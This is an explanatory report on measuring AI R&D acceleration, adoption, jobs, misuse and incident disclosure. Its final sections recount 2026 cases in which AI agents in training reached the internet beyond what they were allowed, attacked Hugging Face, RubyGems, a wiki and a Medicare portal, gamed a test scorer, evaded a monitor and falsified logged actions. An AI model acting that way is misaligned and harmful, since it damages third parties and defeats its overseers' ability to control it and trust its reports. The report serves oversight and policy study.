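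Anthropic found in April 2026 that the speed-up fell "well short of" a sustained doubling of overall progress due to AI, according to the safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes. In May METR (2026) criticised the reasoning in an Anthropic risk report from February. It thought a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

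By autumn, METR had spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic for its assessment, with access to internal data and staff. It found that models' abilities on well-defined tasks were now improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though this estimate was also very uncertain. On that estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic may still have been right in April, since its models had improved in the meantime.

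METR's estimate of a doubling is the best available, but it may be too high. The baseline period may have been unusually slow, and the tasks are ones that computers can easily check. The public also has to take much of the analysis on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

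METR and Anthropic also disagree about what the evidence shows. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra went further after reading the November assessment, and thought Anthropic had passed the point it calls "dramatic acceleration".

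### Can agents do research on their own?

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists their research and does little of it alone. The safety document for Claude Mythos Preview had likewise described the speed-up as mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. OpenAI's claims are harder to interpret. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company said it had achieved an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI both set this goal and judged whether it had met it. Chan and colleagues point out that GPT-6 Astra failed some of OpenAI's own debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

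Chan and colleagues also cite a more encouraging case, in which an automated system produced a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. They note that workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. An agent might therefore produce publishable work well before it produces work that an expert would rely on.

In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour or training compute. Chan and colleagues, citing this work, say that productivity gains have not yet reached that point but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it.

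### Would outside bottlenecks hold?

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think better technical design can remove the obstacles they expect outside the AI companies. In the joint essay that Asterisk published, they argue that AI as capable as people would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit the pace of progress. With the sepsis tool that failed in hospitals, for example, a million automated researchers could redesign the software overnight, but they would still have to wait for patients to fall ill to find out whether the new version worked.

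The argument is weaker for AI research itself. An agent that changes training code can test the change quickly, without waiting for a hospital or a customer. Chan and colleagues accept that progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower and more expensive feedback. So AI research could accelerate sharply while fields such as medicine benefit much more slowly.

METR's doubling is compatible with both views, because it covers well-defined tasks. In the joint essay, all six writers had expected partial automation to speed up AI research, "but not dramatically so", with some other part of the process becoming the bottleneck. They didn't say how large a speed-up would be dramatic. Narayanan and Kapoor's position would be harder to defend if the pace kept rising and the gains spread to work that computers can't easily check. If the pace levelled off near its present rate even as agents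 led more and more of the research, that would be evidence for the bottlenecks they expect.

### What companies could report

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report on AI R&D automation in a standard form. The reports would go to governments and outside auditors, which would partly address McCandlish's worry about giving competitors a roadmap. Stricter requirements would apply mainly to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or above an agreed level.

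Some of the information would help to estimate how likely an intelligence explosion is. Companies would report how much chips, data, slow experiments and hard-to-automate tasks hold them back. They would also report how they divide research spending among staff, chips for experiments and chips for running automated researchers, which economists need to know to estimate *r*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes some figures on chips, such as the share of computing power for AI research that went to safety work in one week in July (about 6%). That figure may interest the public, but it doesn't give economists the breakdown they need.

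To detect the start of an intelligence explosion, companies would report AI's share of research contributions and the pace of improvement in areas such as algorithmic efficiency. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no precise definition of an intelligence explosion. Without one, a government could collect these figures and still not know what values should concern it.

The proposed reports would also cover how companies supervise the AI systems that do their research, including how a company decides to use a system more widely, where AI influences important research decisions, and which incidents have occurred. This information would be useful even if progress never accelerated again, because an AI agent with access to a company's computers can still do damage.

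Anthropic has published figures of this kind too. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it was carried out and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. An auditor could test this by planting known violations and counting how many the monitor catches.

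### Compute and spending

Outsiders can track some inputs to AI development without a company's permission. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A government could therefore notice a company assembling the chips for a much larger training run long before the model existed.

Chips alone are a poor guide to progress, though. Estimates of algorithmic progress, also collected by Barnett, suggest that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a company trained its models with three times as much computing power as a year earlier, the combined effect would be like having between 9 and 180 times as much, and counting only the chips would miss most of the growth at the upper estimate. METR found that faster growth in compute did not cause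 the recent acceleration at Anthropic, so someone tracking only training compute would have missed that too.

Outsiders also can't easily tell what the chips are used for. A data centre may use similar amounts of electricity whether its models are answering customers or doing research. Companies could make this clear by reporting how they allocate their chips.

Spending shows how much investors and companies are betting on AI. Chan and colleagues say that frontier AI companies are investing more, as a share of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. But a company may spend more because its research is going well or because progress has become more expensive.

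Revenue comes closer to measuring what AI is worth to customers, and it helps pay for more chips. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

Todd points out that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. This difference could explain the apparent acceleration, because the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it, even if neither company speeds up. Suppose one company earns 90 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another earns 10 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second.

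## Measuring use, jobs and misuse

Revenue shows how much customers pay for AI, but not what they do with it. A landlord could use a chatbot to find excuses for rejecting tenants with foreign names, and a rejected tenant could use the same chatbot to write a complaint. Both would pay the same subscription fee, and testing the model would not show which use was more common.

If AI is a normal technology, who uses it and for what matters more than how capable it is. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor list risks that would then deserve far more attention than catastrophes. The list includes entrenched discrimination, massive job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality, a declining free press and mass surveillance. They all come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests, so capability scores are a poor guide to them.

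### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau surveys firms every two weeks about their recent use of AI. Until November 2025 it asked whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, by the corporate-card company Ramp, argues that many firms didn't know how to answer. A software company doesn't produce goods as a factory does, and a firm that used AI only in its finance department might have said no. When the bureau changed the question to ask about "any business function", the share of firms saying yes nearly doubled, to 18%.

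Most of the recent rise in measured AI use by firms came from a change in the survey question. About 9% of firms used AI in mid-2025, judging by figures from the Federal Reserve (2026), and TechInformed gives just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. At the pace implied by these two figures, about half of all firms would be using AI by mid-2027. Under the new wording alone, the share rose from 18% to 21% in about five months, which would take it to only about 30% by mid-2027. Poleg, whose dashboard tracks the survey, shows the two wordings as separate series for this reason. Running both wordings for a period would let statisticians join the two series, as they do when products are replaced in an inflation index.

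The answer also depends on whether analysts count firms or the workers they employ. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a supplement to the same survey, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. The second figure is higher because large firms use AI more. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. The 32% includes every worker at a firm that uses AI, even if only the sales team has a chatbot. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also found that 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions.

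Narayanan and Kapoor want adoption figures to cover how much people use AI, whether it replaces their work or helps with it, and how much depends on the result. They compare generative AI with personal computers to show why. Within two years of its first mass-market product, generative AI had reached twice the share of US adults that PCs reached in three years. But a PC was expensive and a chatbot can be free, so trying a chatbot is much weaker evidence of a change in someone's work than buying a PC was.

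The survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, which could give officials some warning of a surge. These forecasts used to be too high. In late 2023, firms' answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%. TechInformed reports that by late 2025 the forecasts were close to actual use.

### Young workers and the 19% gap

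Economists can use payroll records to track jobs more closely than most other effects on Narayanan and Kapoor's list. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used anonymised records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million US workers. They selected firms that appeared in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They ranked occupations by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by a language model and divided them into five groups.

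Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two most exposed groups of occupations fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three grew by about 10%. The authors say that young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace, since 89% of the starting number is 19% less than 110%. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

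The 19% gap does not mean that AI destroyed 19% of young people's jobs. Almost half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only about 2%. The gap also can't be compared directly with the headline declines in earlier versions of the study, 13% and then 16%, because those were calculated differently. By the current method, the gap grew by four percentage points in a year, from 15% to 19%, rather than the six points that a comparison with the 13% figure would suggest.

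The gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. A law requiring companies to report AI-related layoffs would therefore miss most of what the study found. Companies could report hiring by age and occupation instead, but they would struggle to say whom they would have hired without AI.

The best evidence that AI is responsible for the fall in young people's employment comes from how people use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index classifies requests to Claude by whether the user is handing over a task or getting help with it. Young people's employment fell in the occupations where users mostly hand tasks over, and this association weakened steadily with age. In occupations where users mostly get help, employment was flat or rising.

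To check whether other differences between occupations could explain the gap, the researchers also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, at firms in the data since 2018. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap for ages 22–25, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 11 to 25 |
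| Exposure to interest rates | 18 | 10 to 26 |
| Working from home | 15 | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with a college education | 9 | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8 | −3 to 19 |

Adjusting for education makes the largest difference, but that result is hard to interpret. Graduates may be having a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that exposed and unexposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. They present their results as descriptive and don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

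### Remote work as a rival explanation

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work explains much of the decline in junior hiring. Managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners from a distance, so firms with remote staff have a reason to hire people who already know the job. The study covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. When analysed separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI mostly disappeared.

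The economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. Federal Reserve researchers found that remote work could account for as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic, according to Fortune (2026). In jobs that people must do in person, such as nursing, the gap between younger and older workers widened briefly in 2020 and then returned to normal. Joshua Mask's research on new workers, summarised by Temple University (2026), found lower pay in occupations exposed to remote work but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI.

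Yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, and most of the gap they found remained. This may be because the two studies measure different things. If a firm halves its hiring of both juniors and seniors, the juniors' share of new hires stays the same, but the firm will soon employ fewer young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also have data up to June 2026, whereas Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, and they say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI.

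People can do many of the most AI-exposed jobs from home, which makes it hard to separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. Comparing software developers with electricians doesn't help, because developers rank high on both measures and electricians rank low on both. Separating the effects requires occupations that rank high on one measure and low on the other, and there are fewer of those. The two causes may also work together. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work broke junior jobs into separate, routine tasks, which made them easier to automate.

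The cause matters because the remedies differ. If remote supervision is the problem, firms could manage beginners better, but Lambert and Schindler think more drastic policies would be necessary if AI were the main cause. More data should help identify the cause. If remote work stays at about its present level while the employment gap keeps widening as AI improves, remote work will become a less convincing explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they will update their main results every month.

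Unemployment among recent graduates is a cruder measure. It was 5.6% in March 2026, compared with 4.2% for all workers, and Fortune notes that many would-be office workers blame AI. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are considerably less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. That suggests the job market is weak for young people generally, although AI could still be having an additional effect on graduates.

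### More code, but not many more releases

AI's effect on output should appear first in software, since programmers adopted it early and leave detailed records of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers with data on their use of AI tools. They counted *commits*, the batches of changes developers save to a project. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Interactive agents brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

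The effect shrank at every later stage. According to MIT Sloan, the 180% increase in commits came with 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reports that the latest tools increased lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

They explain this by human bottlenecks. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and approve the release. Economists describe how easily one input can replace another by an *elasticity of substitution*, and the study estimates it at 0.25 between AI and human effort, which is low. A standard formula shows what that implies. If coding and the remaining human work are equally important, then

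output = (½*C*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

where *C* is the amount of coding and *H* the amount of other work, both equal to 1 at the start. The exponent of −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. If *C* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24%. With unlimited coding it would still rise by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but they give a figure close to the increase in releases that the study observed.

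A finance ministry that looked only at commits might expect software firms to produce nearly three times as much, and badly overestimate the taxes they will pay. Releases are an imperfect measure too, because they don't show whether the software got better, and a tool that a company builds for its own staff may never appear in a marketplace. The gap between commits and releases could also narrow as firms reorganise their work, as factory owners eventually did to use electricity.

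### What company reports show about misuse

AI misuse can be common even when organisations are slow to adopt AI. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their Knight Institute essay of May 2026, attackers can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. A criminal can start using an AI tool right away, while a hospital may need years to approve it and retrain staff. Officials therefore need separate data on misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2025 of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI.

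AI companies have some of this knowledge, because requests to their hosted models pass through their computers. Anthropic and others publish threat reports about misuse they have detected. A good report can show how criminals are using a model and how the scheme works, which may help banks or hospitals recognise the next attempt.

AI companies' misuse reports can't show how common misuse is. Suppose a company closes 100 fraudulent accounts one year and 200 the next. If it caught 20% of them in the first year and 50% in the second, the true number fell from 500 to 400 while the published number doubled. The reports also leave out misuse of open-weight models that people run themselves, and any cases the company chooses not to publish. They may not establish whether the criminal needed AI, since ordinary software or a search engine might have worked as well.

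Outside investigators could help estimate how much misuse a company fails to detect. For example, the company and an independent team might each search the same month's records for fraudulent accounts. If the company finds 60, the team finds 50, and 20 accounts are on both lists, then the company has found 20 of the team's 50, or 40%. If it found the same share of all fraudulent accounts, there were 150 in total, and 60 are on neither list. Biologists use this method to count fish. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to catch the same careless criminals.

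Other data could come from the steps an attacker must take after using a chatbot. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better screening of synthetic DNA orders and tracking of access to dangerous materials. They propose these measures as defences, but the records would also show whether suspicious orders were increasing, including orders from people who use open-weight models. They wouldn't show how many of the buyers had help from AI.

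### The privacy of usage data

To find misuse, a company has to examine what people type, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Collecting more context makes the intrusion worse. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss giving a chatbot access to a user's web search history so it can judge whether a request is malicious. They count this among the centralised safety measures that, with limited exceptions, they expect to make AI risks worse in the long run.

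Research on jobs requires much less detail. The Anthropic Economic Index reports the share of requests for each kind of task and leaves out tasks with fewer than a minimum number of requests. This minimum makes it harder to trace a figure to one person, but it also hides rare misuse. If ten people in a country asked for help with a dangerous pathogen, their requests would probably fall below the minimum, though a security service would want to know about them. A company therefore needs separate systems for publishing statistics and for finding attackers, with strict limits on who can read what the second one finds.

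Surveys can sometimes collect sensitive information without learning anyone's true answer. For example, researchers might want to know how many employees give confidential documents to a chatbot. Each employee tosses a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the employee tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. When the true share is 10%, about 30% will say yes: 5% truthfully and 25% because of the coin. The researchers can subtract 25 and double the result to estimate the true share, but a yes from any one employee doesn't prove that the employee shared anything. In this example, the method needs about nine times as many people to be as precise as a direct question answered honestly.

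### Where the two sides expect different readings

Narayanan and Kapoor say they have tried to make predictions that can show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology. The table lists some measurements on which they and AI 2027 should eventually disagree. The entries are inferences from each side's published arguments, not quoted forecasts.

| Measurement | If AI is a normal technology | If AI 2027 is broadly right |
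|---|---|---|
| Share of work hours that involve AI | Rises gradually over decades | May stay low for a few years, then rises very fast |
| Use in high-stakes work such as medicine | Stays well behind what models can do in tests | Catches up quickly once systems are superhuman |
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs | Spend more of their time supervising AI | Lose work as AI needs less supervision |
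| Gap between code written and software released | Persists while people remain the bottleneck | Closes as AI takes over reviewing and planning |

The 19% gap for young workers is consistent with both views. Narayanan and Kapoor expect heavy losses in some occupations and accept that copywriters and translators have already suffered them. A similar gap among experienced workers across many occupations would be much harder for them to explain.

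Stable national statistics don't show whether AI is a normal technology either. Narayanan and Kapoor's May essay describes the journalist Derek Thompson's view that a normal technology would produce average GDP growth and unemployment below 5%. But the AI 2027 authors could expect the same figures in 2026, because their median dates for strong AGI range from 2030 to 2035. For the data to test the two views, both sides would have to state in advance what they expect by a particular year, such as how many programmers over 40 will have jobs in 2030.

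## Detecting and recording incidents

An AI incident has to pass through several stages before anyone can learn from it. Someone has to notice that something is wrong (*detection*), then work out which AI system was responsible and who was running it (*attribution*). *Disclosure* to the people affected, and then to the public, may take much longer. Investigators also have to analyse what happened and correct any mistakes in their account. An incident can drop out of the record at any of these stages.

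Several incidents in 2026 tested the whole chain. In each, AI agents that a company was training or testing misused someone else's computer systems. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, RubyGems distributes code written in the Ruby programming language, and DSEwiki is a long-dormant German site for software developers. The Australian case involved a website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. A dash means the accounts discussed below give no date or name.

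| Case | When it happened | Who noticed | Affected party learned which company was responsible | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three organisations (Anthropic's agents) | From April | – | – | 30 July |
| RubyGems (OpenAI's agents) | 5 May to 18 June | RubyGems, by 12 May | September | Of the attack, 12 May; of OpenAI's role, by 12 September |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI's agent) | 18 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
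| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Of the attack, 16 July; of OpenAI's role, 21 July |
| DSEwiki (OpenAI's agents) | – | Outside researchers | – | 4 September |

### Who notices, and how long it takes

Two of the victims, Hugging Face and RubyGems, noticed the attacks themselves. Hugging Face stopped the intruders with the help of AI-based defences, according to Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) reports that the company went to the FBI without knowing who or what had attacked it. RubyGems received more than 2,000 malicious packages, most of them over two days, and closed new registrations for four days, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack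 against its infrastructure*. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti dietro l'attacco a RubyGems di maggio* reports that responders assumed people were behind the attack, and that the agents uploaded another 88 packages after registrations reopened.

The RubyGems attack went unattributed for four months until a group of outsiders traced it to OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, describes the clues found by Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx. Many packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and the agents had fetched the same sort of files as those on DSEwiki. The same researchers had helped to expose the wiki case a week earlier, after finding roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a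 wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. The company later confirmed its role in the RubyGems attack.

OpenAI was clearly the first to notice only one of its four cases in the table, the Medicare breach. But the table probably overstates how often victims and outsiders notice incidents, because an incident that nobody outside the company sees becomes public only if the company finds it and decides to publish. The agency that runs the Medicare portal did not know about the breach until OpenAI wrote to it.

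OpenAI saw signs of trouble before the Hugging Face attack, according to its technical report of 26 August. In late May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test of hacking ability, but they advised that the test didn't need to stop. Another alert on 5 July revealed that agents had taken over an internal service. Staff shut the service down and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later.

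The alarms worked, but the people who saw them didn't understand what they meant. The managers responsible for incident response didn't realize how significant the agents' messages to one another were. OpenAI noticed further suspicious activity only on 19 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company learned of its own role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

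The Medicare case was much slower. OpenAI emailed the agency, Services Australia, 84 days after the breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Documents tabled in parliament, summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show that OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. OpenAI took at least another 29 days to tell the agency, a gap it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

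The Australian government then added its own delays. OpenAI had written to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day, and nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 23 September, 97 days after the breach.

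A rule that companies must notify victims within three days of discovering an incident would have cut the 84 days by about 26. Most of the rest passed before OpenAI knew about the incident, so only better detection could have shortened that part of the delay. The harm in this case seems to have been small. The agent had been researching public spending on medicine, and investigators found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

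A late warning can matter even when an attack fails. On 12 May the agents at RubyGems tried to exploit a flaw that might have let them steal users' access keys. Ruby Central, the nonprofit that runs the service, says the attempt failed, but nobody at RubyGems discovered the flaw until July, and criminals could have found it before then. A prompt warning from OpenAI would have let RubyGems repair it about two months sooner.

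Anthropic published its own cases, which took place in misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* relays Anthropic's explanation that the instructions said there was no internet access and set no limits on what the model could enter, so the model treated real systems as part of the exercise. This cause looks rather different from the one at OpenAI, where the agents' instructions did restrict how they could solve their tasks.

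### What outsiders could establish about Hugging Face

At OpenAI's invitation, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at the company examining how its agents had behaved. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

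The investigators also found a likely motive. The agents were taking a hacking test in which perhaps 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer, and the attack seems to have been mainly a search for clues about how the scorer worked. In their logged reasoning, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. They spent much of their effort evading a check that OpenAI had never switched on.

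This account is detailed, but its evidence has gaps. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which they think covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded actions. All the known falsifications were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read in six days, so AI agents did much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents made mistakes that nobody caught for some time, and one write-up did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but doubted that they would have noticed if it had.

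OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. These did not include whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. The question about a wider pattern proved important, because the wiki, RubyGems and Medicare cases became public within a month of the report.

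The investigators also could not experiment on the main model involved, an internal research model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away after the incident. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that nobody outside the company could test whether the model would do the same thing again. METR had already said that a thorough inquiry would require running every model involved and searching its training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

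OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that this took out nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also say they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their findings. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that US air-crash investigators have.

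### A security failure or an alignment failure?

Many people who worry about extreme risks saw the attack as a failure of alignment. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The fear is that agents will learn to reason covertly, making future incidents more damaging and harder to notice. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* urged AI companies to lobby for a coordinated slowdown.

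Security specialists were more inclined to blame carelessness. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses OpenAI's monitoring gaps and missed warnings. OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* coverage.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) proposed a middle position on 14 September in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They agree with the specialists that the Hugging Face attack was primarily a security problem. They say OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods of *control* (security for AI agents) would have prevented the attack. But they don't think control is solved, because the methods will have to improve as agents do. They expect extra money to do more good if it is spent on control than on alignment. They also want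 companies to be liable for what their agents do.

The essay is unusually open about its authors' earlier mistakes. They had paid too little attention to dangers during a model's development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how uneven AI's abilities would be, and so how quickly it could improve at hacking in particular. The first admission is a substantial concession, because they had thought the risks of AI came mainly from its deployment. It also strengthens the case for monitoring inside AI companies before release.

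Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support what they call the *continuity hypothesis*, because rogue behaviour became obvious and caused a public outcry while agents were still far from doing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks. The details partly support this. For example, one agent at RubyGems left a comment in its code describing the code as malicious.

The table is less reassuring, because OpenAI took weeks to notice the Medicare breach and RubyGems waited four months to learn who had attacked it. The table would also omit any well-hidden incident. Wijk and colleagues offer a partial answer. If agents had managed to erase the evidence completely, the investigators would expect to find some cases of intermediate skill too, but they found only crude ones. Companies could check further for hidden incidents by searching their old records with better tools. More clumsy incidents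 like the known ones would support Kapoor and Narayanan's view, while a series of skilfully concealed ones would count against it.

What an incident report should contain depends on whether it is used to assess security or alignment. Engineers assessing security need to know which barrier failed and what staff did about the alarms, while researchers assessing alignment need the agent's logged reasoning and training history. The Hugging Face inquiry included the reasoning, but most of the other information was outside its scope.

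### Lessons from aviation and product recalls

Aviation has separate systems for mistakes and crashes. American pilots who make a mistake can report it in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, but crimes and accidents don't qualify. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, can demand evidence and publishes its findings. Courts may not use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so its investigations can concentrate on causes.

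Unlike a crash, which is hard to hide, an agent's break-in may leave no visible damage. Chris Parker of the University of Virginia, whom Buie-Moltz interviewed, prefers the comparison with product recalls. A manufacturer may know of a defect that neither customers nor regulators can see, so it needs both a reason to come forward and credible consequences if it doesn't. The comparison is weaker for repairs, because a carmaker can replace a faulty brake, but an AI developer may not know which part of a model's training produced the fault.

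An AI reporting system first needs a definition of what counts as an incident. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees of lost control, from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict", based on how severe and persistent the consequences are. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses warning levels that depend partly on where a problem appears. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, and level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use. The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale because the agents were in a research environment but damaged another company's live systems. A report should therefore record separately where the agent was running and who was affected.

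The threshold for reporting matters too. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of billions of runs. If one run in a million broke a rule, a billion runs would produce 1,000 reports, most of them trivial. Companies could report each case where an agent enters an outsider's system or defeats a security barrier individually, and give only totals for the rest.

That threshold would include near misses such as the events behind the alert of 27 June, when agents had defeated internal barriers but had not yet attacked Hugging Face. Near misses can reveal a weakness before it harms anyone outside the company. If OpenAI had shared a confidential report with other developers in June, Anthropic might have checked its own tests sooner.

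Confidentiality is harder to handle when an incident has a victim. Publishing a flaw before its owner has fixed it helps criminals, so OpenAI has good reason to tell the victim first. OpenAI's reporting framework, published on 16 September, puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware. The public may have to wait in such cases, but the victim should be told immediately, through a contact monitored day and night.

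Victims may also want to keep an incident quiet. A security official at Services Australia planned to seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Government staff were worried about press coverage as well as security. Security researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish whether or not the owner agrees. A similar deadline would stop either side from delaying disclosure indefinitely.

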